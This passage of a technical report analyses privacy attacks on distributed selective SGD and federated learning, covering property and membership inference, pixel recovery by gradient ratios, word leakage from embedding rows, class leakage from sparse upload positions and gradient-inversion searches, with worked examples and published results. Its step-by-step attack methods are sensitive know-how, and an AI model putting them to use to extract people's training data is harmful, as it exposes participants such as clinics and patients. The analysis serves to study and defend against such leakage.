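These AUCs are higher than a rough calculation predicts. Suppose the classifier's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for batches with the property and one for batches without. An AUC of 0.93 then means that the curves' centres are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. If all entries were independent and equally useful, keeping a tenth of them would divide that distance by √10 and lower AUC to about 0.68. The actual AUC was 0.84 for region and 0.90 for gender. For truthfulness, the same calculation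 predicts 0.77, but the actual AUC was 0.94. The entries must therefore repeat much of the same information, unless the ones participants sent were far more useful than the rest.

Gradients contain repeated information. In the first layer of the 2015 digit network, each weight's gradient for a single image is the brightness of one of 1,024 pixels multiplied by the error of one of 128 units. The gradients of the layer's 131,072 weights are therefore determined by only 1,152 numbers, and every unit's gradients follow the same pattern at a different scale. Averaging over a batch blurs this pattern, but the review test used batches of only 12 reviews.

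The attacker also discards most of each gradient before classifying it, using max pooling to keep the number of inputs manageable. This splits the gradient into blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Melis and colleagues don't say how the participants chose which entries to send. If they sent the largest, as DSSGD's more accurate rule does, many of the values that pooling would have kept were also sent to the server.

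The table doesn't include rates below 10%, so sending fewer entries might still protect against the attack. Excluding its word vectors, the review model has about 385,000 parameters, so sending even 1% would give the attacker about 3,850 numbers to answer a yes/no question about 12 reviews. That makes strong protection unlikely, but confirming this would require a test.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, didn't help either. Melis and colleagues found that it made the attack stronger, even though it leaves the attacker fewer active units to learn from. The attack's AUC for inferring region rose from 0.94 with 10% of units dropped to 0.99 with 90% dropped, while the model's own AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84. They suggest that dropout forces the remaining units to carry more informative features.

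The review test used uploads after every batch, so DSSGD's longer gap between uploads probably protects participants more than the scores suggest. Melis and colleagues came closer to that gap with federated averaging, in which each of three or five participants trained on all its data before sending its model. Photos of one person made up 80% of one participant's data. The attacker clearly detected two of the faces and failed to detect two others. The participants sent their full models, so the test doesn't show how well an attack would work on sparse updates that each cover an epoch.

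### Limits on property inference

The attack weakens as more participants join, because each one sees only the sum of the others' updates. On face photos, AUC was still about 0.8 with 12 participants and then fell. Some writers of online reviews remained identifiable among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

Sparse uploads may weaken the protection that comes from having many participants. If 11 other participants each send their full update, every parameter changes by the sum of 11 contributions. If each sends a random 1% of the entries, about 95% of the parameters that change each contain only one participant's contribution. At 10%, the share is about 56%. The attacker therefore sees most of the values unmixed, although it still doesn't know which entries came from the same participant and so can't simply sort the sum into separate uploads. The partial-sharing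 test had only two participants, so it couldn't show whether this matters.

Asynchronous exchange could help an attacker in another way, because a participant that downloads often might catch some uploads one at a time.

An attacker also needs suitable labelled data. Photos of people with and without glasses are easy to find, but detecting a particular person requires photos of that person, and recognising an author requires enough of that author's writing. Even with good data, the attack fails if the shared model's internal representations don't separate inputs that have the property from those that don't, which may be why two of the faces went undetected.

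Finally, a successful attacker may not know whose data has the property. With two participants, it must be the other one's. With more, the attacker has to use other knowledge, such as who is likely to know the person in the photos. Timing can also help. In one test, a participant with photos of a certain person joined after 250 rounds, and the attacker's score jumped from near 0 to almost 1. Melis and colleagues argue that leaking someone's medical condition or whereabouts is a privacy breach even if the attacker can't trace it to a participant. That is most convincing when the leaked fact itself identifies the person. It is less convincing when the attacker learns only that one of 12 clinics treats smokers, since that harms nobody in particular.

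### Why hiding one record does not hide a property

Record-level differential privacy limits membership inference, which concerns a single record, but a property usually involves many. Turning a dataset with ten photos of Alice into one with none takes ten replacements. Each can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so together they can change it by up to e^(10ε). With ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 73% sure that any one photo is in the data, but up to 99.995% sure that Alice is. If 300 of a participant's 600 photos show people with glasses, the factor is e^300, which is too large to give any useful protection.

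Hiding the property requires enough noise to mask a participant's entire dataset. When Melis and colleagues added this much noise in training with up to 30 participants, their model did not learn.

### Was this record in the training data?

Shokri, the scheme's other inventor, studied membership inference with Nasr and colleagues. Training reduces the model's error on each training record, which pushes the gradient for that record towards zero. The gradient for a similar record outside the training data tends to stay larger. The attacker therefore computes a candidate record's gradient on several saved versions of the model and feeds the results to a classifier trained on records whose membership is known.

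An active attacker changes the shared model to raise its error on the candidate record. During the next epoch of training, that error falls much more if another participant has the record than if nobody does.

The attacker in the main tests had a large advantage. Each participant trained on 30,000 images, and the attacker already knew 15,000 of the victim's. A separate version of the attack, tested on finished models, worked without knowing which records were members and was only slightly less accurate, scoring 71.2% instead of 74.3% against one large network. The networks also varied in how closely they fitted their training data, and AlexNet classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones. The 2015 digit networks were almost as accurate on new images as on training images, so an attacker would have much less to detect.

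The server inferred membership more accurately from later updates. With five updates from the first 25 epochs of training AlexNet, it guessed correctly 57.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% with five updates from epochs 100 to 300. Early in training, the model mostly learns features that all images share, and later it fits individual images. A group that stops training early therefore reveals less about its records.

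Membership inference, like property inference, became less accurate with more participants. When a participant attacked the others on AlexNet, it guessed correctly 89.0% of the time in a group of two, 78.1% in a group of three, 76.7% in a group of four and 67.2% in a group of five.

Partial uploads don't prevent a participant from trying this attack, because the participant can compute the candidate record's whole gradient from its own copy of the shared model, which is usually complete in DSSGD. Withholding gradient entries would help only if it made the model fit the victim's records less closely. The attacker doesn't need the whole gradient either. In tests on a trained AlexNet, the attack was 75.10% accurate using only the last layer's gradient and 75.18% accurate using all the layers' gradients and outputs.

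### Membership tests with sparse updates

Li and colleagues measured whether training with sparse gradients makes the finished model safer. Their three tests look only at the model's outputs, for example at whether its error on a record is unusually low. They never examine the compressed gradients, so their success rates show what someone who uses the model could learn, but not what a server could learn from uploads. These are the results for the test based on error, where guessing scores about 50%:

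| Images | No compression | Top-k, strongest | Top-k, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.3% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 55.7% | 69.5% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the attack barely worked even without compression, so sparsity could not reduce its success rate by much. The fall on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, is large, but Li and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy, and a model that has learned less will also have memorised less. Sending less data was not enough by itself to cause the fall, because a method that compresses gradients just as much by approximating them with smaller matrices left the success rate at 70.2%.

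A server that sees each participant's upload can use a stronger test. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, measure how closely an uploaded gradient u points in the same direction as the gradient g of the candidate record:

similarity = (u · g) / (|u| |g|)

If the participant trained on the record, the similarity should be higher than for other participants' uploads in the same round. If nobody's data overlaps, most of those other uploads can't include the record, so the server uses them to estimate how high the similarity would be by chance. It averages the results over many rounds and doesn't need any records already known to be in the training data. With a DSSGD update, the attack would flip the sign, since an update moves against the gradient. In a test where ten participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 for 300 rounds and uploaded everything, the attack found 69% of the training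 images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The best earlier attack tested found 44%. Against an image generator, the new attack found only 4.5%.

Sparse uploads preserve similarity fairly well because the largest entries determine most of an update's direction. In the worked example of a DSSGD round, participant A sent two of eight values, one of them truncated, and the similarity between what A sent and its full update is 0.93. The similarity would be lower in a real network at a 1% upload rate, but a server that averages over hundreds of rounds can use weak evidence.

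Zhu and colleagues report that their attack withstood six defences, including setting the smallest entries to zero. They removed between 10% and 99% of the entries and judged the defence by the overall trade-off between the model's error and the attack's success, so their claim doesn't mean that the attack was unaffected at every level of sparsity.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, give more direct figures. Ten participants trained for one epoch between uploads, as in DSSGD, and some of them sent only their largest entries. The AUC scores for the stronger version of the attack by Zhu and colleagues, when two of the ten did this, were:

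| Images | Full updates | Largest entries only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Six other attacks also did about as well as before. The rise on CIFAR-100 may have occurred because Bai and colleagues tried two levels of sparsity and reported whichever gave the attacker the better score. A more serious problem is that they list "sparsity rates" of 0.1 and 0.2 without saying whether participants kept or dropped that share. If participants dropped it, they still sent at least 80% of each update, and we can learn little about DSSGD from the result. The model's accuracy hardly changed, which fits either reading.

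Their tests with full updates also suggest that clinics with different kinds of patients would be easier to attack. With 0.1% false alarms, the attack found 13% of the training images when all ten participants had the same mix of classes, and 76% when the mixes were very uneven. With uneven mixes, other participants' uploads resemble the victim's much less, so the victim's records stand out.

Sparse uploads may protect better against attacks that need exact relations between gradient entries. *FISGuard* (2026) describes *ProjRes*, an attack on participants who train language models together. In a linear layer, each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the internal vectors that represent the batch's text. The server computes the vector for a candidate text and checks whether a weighted sum of the rows can reproduce it. A small remainder suggests that the text was in the batch. Setting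 most entries to zero would break many of these relations, whereas it only makes a similarity score noisier.

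## Reading data directly from the shared entries

The server can sometimes calculate a training input from the numbers it receives, without the labelled examples or candidate record that property and membership attacks need. Phong, Aono and colleagues raised this objection to the 2015 scheme in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) and proposed encrypting the uploads. The positions of the uploaded entries can also reveal data, even to someone who never sees the values.

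### Dividing one slope by another

Take one unit in the first layer of a fully connected network. It multiplies each input x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the products and adds a constant b, called the bias:

z = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + b

Let δ be the unit's error signal, which is how fast the error E would rise if z went up a little. Raising w_j slightly raises z by x_j times as much, while raising b raises z by exactly the same amount. The slopes are therefore

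∂E/∂w_j = δ · x_j and ∂E/∂b = δ

Dividing the first by the second gives x_j whenever δ is nonzero. The attacker does not need to know δ, the label, or anything about the later layers in advance.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2), all four weights are 1 and the bias is 0. The output is 1.8. If the right answer is 2 and E is the squared difference, δ is 2 × (1.8 − 2) = −0.4. The weight slopes are (−0.36, −0.04, −0.24, −0.08) and the bias slope is −0.4. Dividing each weight slope by the bias slope gives the four brightness values exactly.

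A participant that takes one step uploads the change in its parameters instead of the slopes, but the attack works just as well because the ratios are the same. With a learning rate of 0.01, the changes are (0.0036, 0.0004, 0.0024, 0.0008) for the weights and 0.004 for the bias. Without the bias change, the attacker still gets the image at an unknown contrast, because the four weight changes are proportional to the pixels.

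### Keeping only the largest entries

If the participant sends only the largest three of its five changes, the server receives 0.004 for the bias, 0.0036 for the first pixel and 0.0024 for the third. From these it recovers the two brightest pixels, 0.9 and 0.6, exactly. It can also infer that the other two are no brighter than 0.6, since their changes would otherwise have been among the largest three.

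Selecting entries by size helps the attacker here. Every weight change in a unit contains the same factor δ, so the brightest pixels produce the largest changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the bias change is at least as large as any weight change, so the participant also sends the number that the attacker divides by. For a white digit on a black background, the background entries drop out first.

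Shokri and Shmatikov rescaled their images by subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, which changes the order slightly. With an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a black pixel becomes −0.33 and a white one becomes 3. White pixels have the largest changes, followed by the bias and then the black pixels, so the strokes still survive best.

This attack has many parameters to read in the 2015 digit MLP, where 131,072 of 140,106 (94%) are weights on pixels. One first-layer unit has 1,024 weights and a bias, which together make up 0.73% of the network, so a 1% upload can hold a complete image. Whether it does depends on how large the changes in the first layer are compared with those in the later layers. The 9,034 parameters that are not pixel weights could in principle fill all 1,401 places in a 1% upload. In a 10% upload, at least 4,976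 of the 14,010 entries must be pixel weights.

Choosing entries at random doesn't solve the problem, because every unit sees the same image. Say a second unit has an error signal of 0.2, so its weight slopes are (0.18, 0.02, 0.12, 0.04). The participant sends the first unit's entries for pixels 1 and 3 and the second unit's entries for pixels 3 and 4. The first pair shows that pixel 1 is 1.5 times as bright as pixel 3, and the second pair shows that pixel 4 is a third as bright as pixel 3. The server can therefore work out the relative brightness of three pixels from four of the ten slopes, none of which is a bias slope.

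Truncation distorts the picture more. With the 2015 limit of γ = 0.001, the changes for pixels 1 and 3 and for the bias all become 0.001, so the attacker recovers a value of 1 for both pixels. This removes the shades but not the outline, which is usually enough to read a digit.

Melis and colleagues criticized the attack of Phong and colleagues for recovering inputs only partially, assuming a batch of one image, and being evaluated only on MNIST, where all images of a digit look alike. The single-image assumption is the main weakness. Melis and colleagues also suggested, as they had about the GAN attack, that it might not tell a training image from another of its class. That objection is weak here, because the ratio gives the pixel values of the particular image that produced the gradient, whether or not it looks like others in its class.

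### What an epoch does to the ratio

Each DSSGD upload covers a whole epoch. Even with mini-batches of one, the changes that a participant with 600 images makes to a unit's weights and bias are sums over 600 steps, and dividing them gives

Σ δ_t · x_(j,t) / Σ δ_t

where δ_t is the error signal at step t and x_(j,t) is pixel j of the image used then. This is a mixture of all the images, weighted by their error signals. A mini-batch has the same effect within a single step.

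The mixture may not look like an image. Adding a second picture, (0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7), with an error signal of 0.3 gives summed weight slopes of (−0.33, 0.20, −0.18, 0.13) and a summed bias slope of −0.1. The ratios are then (3.3, −2.0, 1.8, −1.3), which is four times the first picture minus three times the second. The attacker can tell from the impossible brightness values that it has a mixture, but can't use them to separate the pictures. If both error signals had been −0.4, the ratios would have been the plain average of the two pictures.

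Phong later made a similar argument himself. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission*, Phong and Phuong (2018) propose that participants train locally and then pass on all their weights, encrypted. They reason that the weights combine many gradients and so leak less than a single gradient does. An attacker who knows the weights before and after training would have to solve a nonlinear system with fewer equations than unknowns. Phong and Phuong present this as an advantage over the 2015 scheme, which they describe as uploading a selected part, perhaps 1% to 10%, of the local gradients. But a DSSGD upload is also the difference between the weights before and after many steps, so it has much the same protection.

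For the 2015 MLP, a full update gives at most 140,106 equations, while 600 images have 614,400 pixels, so an attacker cannot solve for every pixel from the equations alone. But most of a digit image is black, and an attacker who knows that has far fewer unknowns. The number of unknowns also depends on how many images a participant holds. A full update has more entries than there are pixels in 136 images, and a 10% upload has more than there are in 13. A small clinic could hold fewer images than these.

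The mixture may also become less even as training goes on. An image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has an error signal near zero and adds almost nothing to the sum. If the network gets only six of a participant's 600 images wrong, those six, which would tend to be unusual images, probably dominate the changes in a late epoch.

### When one image stands alone

The ratio is exact again if only one image affects a unit. This can happen with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their sum z is negative. An image that leaves a unit at zero contributes no slope to its weights or bias. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) shows that a unit that only one image in a mini-batch activates therefore gives that image away perfectly. The result extends to many local steps. As long as the same image is the only one to activate the unit, x_j is the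 same in every term of the sum and the error signals cancel:

Σ δ_t · x_j / Σ δ_t = x_j

With 1,000 units and random weights, 4.4% of the active units responded to exactly one image in a batch of 100 ImageNet photographs. This let an attacker who only watched extract 21.8% of the photographs.

Whether this threatens DSSGD depends on how rarely a unit responds. Suppose each of N images activates a unit independently with probability p. The chance that exactly one does is

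N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1)

A unit that responds to a tenth of all images has a 12% chance of isolating a single image in a mini-batch of 32, and practically no chance over an epoch of 600 images. Only a unit that responds to about one image in 600 has a good chance, 37%, of isolating one over the epoch. The 2015 MLP uses ReLUs, but its first layer has only 128 units, so most participants would probably expose few images this way or none. Any exposed images would be unlike the rest, since they activate units that the others don't.

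An active server can extract more data. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* describes "trap weights", which the server sends to a chosen victim in place of the shared model. In each row, a random half of the weights are negative and the other half are positive but slightly smaller in magnitude, so most images give a negative sum and leave the unit at zero. The share of active units that responded to only one photograph rose from 4.4% to 51.4%, and the share of photographs extracted rose from 21.8% to 45.7%. Shokri and Shmatikov assume passive attackers, which excludes this attack, but their protocol gives participants no way to check the parameters they download.

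These figures come from complete gradients. Partial sharing would remove some of the pixels, but it might do less to hide which image is which, because the server divides within one unit's row and the largest entries in that row belong to the most extreme pixels.

The ratio reveals less in a convolutional network. The 2015 CNNs put convolutional layers before the fully connected ones, so the ratio gives the inputs of the first fully connected layer, which for MNIST are 256 computed features instead of 1,024 pixels. Their units also use the tanh function, which never goes completely flat, so every image in a mini-batch contributes something to the sum. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that starts from the ratio and works backwards through the convolutional layers to the image, using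 equations that link each layer's input to its gradients. The paper also gives a version for mini-batches. However, the attacker receives the full gradients, and an attacker on DSSGD would lack most of those equations. Methods that search for an input that fits the gradient, instead of calculating it, can cope better with missing entries.

### Words that leave a mark

For text, an attacker can learn a lot without any division. Models that read text usually begin with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. For any batch, only the rows for words that occur in it can have non-zero slopes. An attacker can therefore tell which words are in the batch from the positions of the non-zero rows.

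Melis and colleagues turned this into a membership test. The attacker lists the words that produced each update, then checks whether any one list contains every word of a given review. The test never misses a review that was in another participant's data, because the batch with that review must contain all its words. But it wrongly identifies an absent review as present when all the review's words happen to occur among the other reviews in some batch.

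They tried this on reviews of doctors from the site Yelp, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and on check-ins from the location service FourSquare, where 30,000 places took the role of words. Two participants trained together for 3,000 iterations. Precision is the share of the attacker's positive verdicts that were correct:

| Reviews per batch | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
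| Precision on Yelp | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

| Location profiles per batch | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on FourSquare | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Larger batches have longer lists, which contain more reviews by chance. Places remain distinctive at larger batch sizes than words do, presumably because two people have fewer places in common than two reviews have words in common.

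DSSGD participants upload once per epoch, which puts them at the far right of the first table. For a participant with 600 reviews, the list covers the whole dataset and is longer than the list for a 512-review batch, so precision would probably be no better than 0.62. If the data stays the same, later epochs produce the same list. But Shokri and Shmatikov let participants use different data in each round, and say that these changes stay confidential. With an embedding layer, the uploads reveal them. If the name of a rare disease suddenly appears in a clinic's list, the server can tell that the clinic has a new kind of record.

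The list also reveals what the reviews are about, regardless of who wrote them. Melis and colleagues used it to infer almost perfectly which kind of doctor a batch of reviews was about, even though the shared model was trained only to predict the score. The words that best identified obstetricians included "pregnancy", "delivery" and "ultrasound", and those for psychiatrists included "depression" and "sessions".

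When a participant sends only a fraction of the update, any word on the list is still certain to be in the data, but the list may miss some words because all their entries were too small to send. The membership test would then start to miss records. A word makes the list if even one number from its row is sent, and each row in the Yelp model has 100 numbers. If a participant sent a random 10% of the numbers that changed, a word would be missing from the list about three times in 100,000. At 1%, it would be missing 37% of the time.

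The real situation is worse, because DSSGD sets its limit as a share of all parameters, including those that didn't change. The Yelp table has 5,000 rows and 500,000 numbers. A batch with 500 different words changes at most 50,000 of them, or 10%. An upload rate of 10% may therefore share every change in the table, although changes in the other layers also count toward the limit.

Limiting the vocabulary to common words helps somewhat. On student reviews, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the precision of the membership test from 0.94 to 0.82, and the model's own AUC from 0.91 to 0.84. On FourSquare, cutting the number of places from 30,000 to 1,000 lowered the attack's precision to 0.52, but the AUC of the model, which predicted users' gender, fell from 0.64 to 0.50, no better than chance.

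### Positions without values

Embedding layers are an extreme case because most of their entries are exactly zero. In other layers nearly every parameter changes, and the participant creates the pattern of positions by selecting the largest changes. This pattern carries information even without the values. In the pixel example, the server could identify the brightest pixels just from the participant's choice of the weights for pixels 1 and 3.

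Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, showed that the positions of the shared entries can reveal which classes a participant's data contains. They studied a server that adds up the uploads inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner. The owner may still be able to observe which memory addresses the enclave touches. With full updates, the enclave touches every address in the same order, but with sparse updates it touches only the addresses of the parameters that each client sent. Kato and colleagues' attacker sees only these positions, so it knows less than a DSSGD server, which also receives the values.

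The simplest version of the attack needs no trained model:

1. The server takes a few labelled images of each class, for example from the data it uses to check the shared model.
2. In each round it computes the shared model's gradient on each class's images and notes the positions of the largest entries.
3. It compares these positions with those that a client sent, and scores each class by the overlap.
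4. It concludes that the client holds the classes with the highest scores.

The score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of positions two sets share divided by the number in either set. In the earlier worked round of DSSGD, A sent parameters 2 and 5 and B sent parameters 2 and 4. They share one of three positions, so their similarity is 1/3. If the server doesn't know how many classes a client holds, it splits the scores into a high group and a low group and picks the high group. Kato and colleagues also trained neural networks to do the matching, but these did clearly better only on MNIST.

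The main tests used 1,000 clients, each holding images from only a few classes. The attack often succeeded when clients had few classes, but identifying all of a client's classes became harder with each additional class. Three rounds were enough for the attack on most datasets, and on MNIST ten reference images per class worked about as well as the full test set of 10,000 images.

A participant that lowers its upload rate to protect its values makes the positions of the entries it sends more informative. On CIFAR-100, where each client held two of the 100 classes, the attack did poorly when clients sent 10% of their entries. When they sent 1.25%, it was right about 90% of the time or more, and at 0.3% almost always. A random guess at one of a client's classes would be right 2% of the time. Kato and colleagues explain that the entries linked to particular classes stand out more as the selection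 shrinks.

Unlike the pixel ratio, this attack does not need a gradient from a single batch. Kato and colleagues' clients trained on all their data and sent the largest entries of the resulting parameter change, as DSSGD participants do. The server computed its reference positions from plain gradients, without local training, and they still matched the clients' positions well enough for the attack to work. The attack would have found nothing in the 2015 experiments only because every participant held a random sample of all ten digits. Clinics that specialise in different diseases are more like Kato and colleagues' clients, and a clinic may want to hide which diseases its patients have.

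Other participants learn less than the server, because in a large group they see only everyone's positions combined.

Encoding the positions more compactly doesn't hide them, because the server has to decode them before it can add the values. DSSGD's random rule doesn't remove the problem either. It picks only among changes of at least τ, so every position still indicates a large change. If few entries reach τ, the participant sends all of them, and the server gets the complete list of large changes. Kato and colleagues regard selection by threshold as almost identical to top-k in this respect. Choosing positions independently of the data, such as purely at random, avoids this risk but reduces accuracy more.

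Shokri and Shmatikov recognised that selection leaks information, and their optional noise covers both the selection and the values. But at a privacy budget of 10 per parameter, an entry that changed by the maximum is still much more likely to pass the noisy check than an unchanged one, and a server that compares thousands of positions over many epochs could exploit that difference. Xu, Zheng and Hua (2025), in *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, note that the positions selected by later schemes with noisy selection may also correlate with the training data. They cite Kato and colleagues' attack as a reason to hide both the positions and the values from the server. Without noise, DSSGD sends the server both in the clear.

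## Rebuilding training inputs from incomplete gradients

Dividing one gradient entry by another recovers an image only if that image alone activates a unit and its pixels reach the unit directly. An attacker can avoid both conditions by searching for the image. It guesses an input, computes the gradient that input would produce, and adjusts the input until its gradient matches the one received. The search works on convolutional networks and on batches of several images, and the attacker can try it on whatever part of a gradient a participant sends. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about how much of the gradient a participant must withhold to make the search fail.

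### Searching for an input that fits

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the attack. The attacker knows the shared parameters w and has the gradient g that a participant computed on its private batch. It then does the following:

1. It fills a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ with random numbers.
2. It computes the shared model's gradient on them.
3. It measures the squared distance between this gradient and g.
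4. It changes x′ and y′ slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, and goes back to step 2.

The objective is

minimise over x′ and y′: ‖∇E(x′, y′; w) − g‖²

The toy model from the start of the report had parameters (3, 1), private input (2, 1), right answer 10 and gradient (−12, −6). Suppose the attacker knows the right answer and guesses the input (1, 1). The output is 4 and the gradient is (−12, −12), so the squared distance from the true gradient is 36. Lowering the second input to 0.5 changes the gradient to (−13, −6.5) and cuts the squared distance to 1.25. At the true input, (2, 1), it is zero.

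Zhu and colleagues recovered single images almost exactly from four datasets, including house numbers and faces. They also recovered nearly complete sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model, by searching for the vectors that represent words inside the model and then matching each vector to the nearest word. The attack handled at most eight images at a time, of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The networks were untrained, and they had replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function because the search needs second derivatives.

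Zhu and colleagues also tested pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero and so has the same effect as sending only the largest. Removing up to 10% of the entries made almost no difference to the reconstructed images. At 20% the images had obvious flaws, and beyond that they were unrecognisable. Pruning seemed to reduce accuracy much less than noise did. The noise that stopped the attack cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%, but they pointed out that other researchers had removed more than 99% of the gradient without losing accuracy. They recommended compression as a practical defence. By this measure, a DSSGD participant who withholds 90% of its update would be quite safe.

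The recommendation combines results from two different procedures. The attack test permanently discarded the removed entries, but the training methods that lose no accuracy use error feedback, so the server gets those entries later.

### Missing entries are not zeros

The 20% threshold also depends on how the attacker treats the missing entries. Suppose the participant in the toy example sends only its larger slope, −12. An attacker who treats the missing slope as zero searches for an input with gradient (−12, 0) and finds (2.55, 0). The true input's gradient is at a squared distance of 36 from that target, so the search rejects the true input. The more entries a participant withholds, the more false zeros this attacker tries to match.

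An adapted attacker compares only the entries in the set S that the participant sent:

minimise over x′ and y′: Σ (∂E/∂w_j (x′, y′) − g_j)², for j in S

The true input, (2, 1), now fits perfectly, but so do (1, 1), (3, −1) and every other point on a curve. If the attacker knows that both inputs are positive whole numbers, only (1, 1) and (2, 1) remain. With the corrected objective, the attacker no longer rules out the true input, but finding it also requires knowledge of what real inputs look like.

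The attacker can refine the objective further for DSSGD. Under the largest-values rule, no missing entry can be larger than the smallest one sent, so the attacker can penalise guesses that break this limit. If an entry was truncated to 0.001, the attacker knows that the true change was at least 0.001.

An attack can also do better with less information if its objective suits the data it gets. In *Learning to Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran an existing search attack on a small language model. It recovered 74% of the words from full gradients and 100% from only the sign of each entry. The full gradient includes the signs, so an ideal attacker would do at least as well with the full gradient as with the signs alone. The 74% was therefore due to a limit of the attack, and the failures of the 2019 attack on pruned gradients may have had the same cause.

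### Counting numbers and pixels

Each number a participant sends gives the attacker one equation, and each pixel is one unknown. For the 2015 networks, this comparison comes out close to even at an upload rate of 1%:

| Network | Numbers in a 1% upload | Values in one image | Images' worth of numbers in a 10% upload | Images per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 1,055 | 1,024 | 10.3 | 600 |
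| SVHN, CNN | 3,135 | 3,072 | 10.2 | 1,000 |
| MNIST, MLP | 1,401 | 1,024 | 13.7 | 600 |
| SVHN, MLP | 4,022 | 3,072 | 13.1 | 1,000 |

Recovery can fail even when there are as many equations as unknowns. The toy model's full gradient gives two equations for two unknowns, but two different inputs satisfy them. The input (6/7, 3/7) gives an output of 3 and a gradient of (−12, −6), the same gradient as the true input (2, 1). A search that passed through (1, 0.5) would probably settle on this false answer. Equations can also be redundant, as those from the first-layer slopes of the MNIST MLP are for a single image, so far fewer than a thousand may be independent in a set of a thousand.

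Recovery may still be possible with too few equations, because real images are far from arbitrary. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to be alike. The positions of the uploaded entries also add information. There are about 2^8,500 ways to choose 1,055 of 105,506 parameters, so the choice alone could in theory carry about 8,500 bits, slightly more than the 8,192 bits needed to store a digit image with 256 brightness levels.

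An alternative to counting is to measure how strongly the result depends on the input. *Theoretically Understanding Data Reconstruction Leakage in Federated Learning* compares attacks by bounding their reconstruction error with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It aims for a fairer comparison than experiments allow, because attack results vary widely from run to run.

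Larger batches help protect the participant's data. A mini-batch of 32 digits has 32,768 unknown pixels, but a 1% upload still has 1,055 numbers. In *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on clients that trained in batches of five digits and shared the whole gradient. An attacker who saw the gradient of a single digit rebuilt it with an error of 0.0008. An attacker who saw only the gradient that the client shared had an error of 0.155, though Wei and colleagues still counted that attack as a success.

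Labels are also harder to recover from a batch. An attacker can calculate the label of a single image from the last layer's gradient, but in a batch of 32 images from ten classes, several images must share a label.

Whole-epoch updates make the search even harder. To test a guess, the attacker has to start from the parameters the participant downloaded, run every training step on the guessed images and compare the resulting changes with the upload. In DSSGD, that can mean 600 steps on 600 unknown images in an unknown order. Ghosh and Bhattacharya showed that modelling the path of local training helps a great deal, but their clients sent complete updates.

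Participants upload every epoch, which also helps the attacker. Over 80 epochs, a participant training the MNIST CNN uploads more numbers at a 10% rate than there are pixels in its 600 images. At 1%, it uploads about as many numbers as there are pixels in 82 images. If the data stays the same across epochs, recovery of the whole dataset at the 10% rate therefore cannot be ruled out by counting alone. Later uploads may add much less than the count suggests, because images that the model already classifies confidently barely affect them.

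### Tests with most of the gradient missing

Wei and colleagues conclude that no single pruning rate works for every dataset. They cite a 2020 study in which pruning began to protect images only after it removed 40% of the gradient entries for MNIST, 50% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for LFW, a set of face photos. The number of classes may explain the difference. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that attacks were more severe on tasks with more classes, possibly because the informative entries are then more concentrated. The face task that Wei and colleagues use has 62 classes, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten each.

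Wei and colleagues say that DSSGD's random rule protects data at most as well as pruning by size, but they give no attack results for it.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tested pruning against a stronger search attack from 2020. It compares the directions of the two gradients instead of their distance, and favours smooth images. They attacked 50 CIFAR-10 images and scored the results with LPIPS, which uses a trained network to measure how different two images look. A score of 0 means identical, and higher scores mean better privacy:

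| Entries removed | Model accuracy | Batch of 1, average | Batch of 1, best | Batch of 32, average | Batch of 32, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 93.2% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The "best" columns show the attacker's most successful image. Images were still recognisable with 90% of the entries removed, and Huang and colleagues concluded that a safe level might be 99.9% or more. Removing that much lowered the model's accuracy by about ten points. Huang and colleagues list the 2019 threshold as 70%, the highest level Zhu and colleagues tested, instead of the 20% Zhu and colleagues reported.

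The batch of 32 was hard to attack even without pruning, but some of its images were reconstructed much better than the average score suggests. With 90% of the entries removed, the best reconstruction from the batch scored 0.31, closer to its original than the average reconstruction of an image attacked on its own. One such reconstruction can expose a patient even if the other 31 images are protected.

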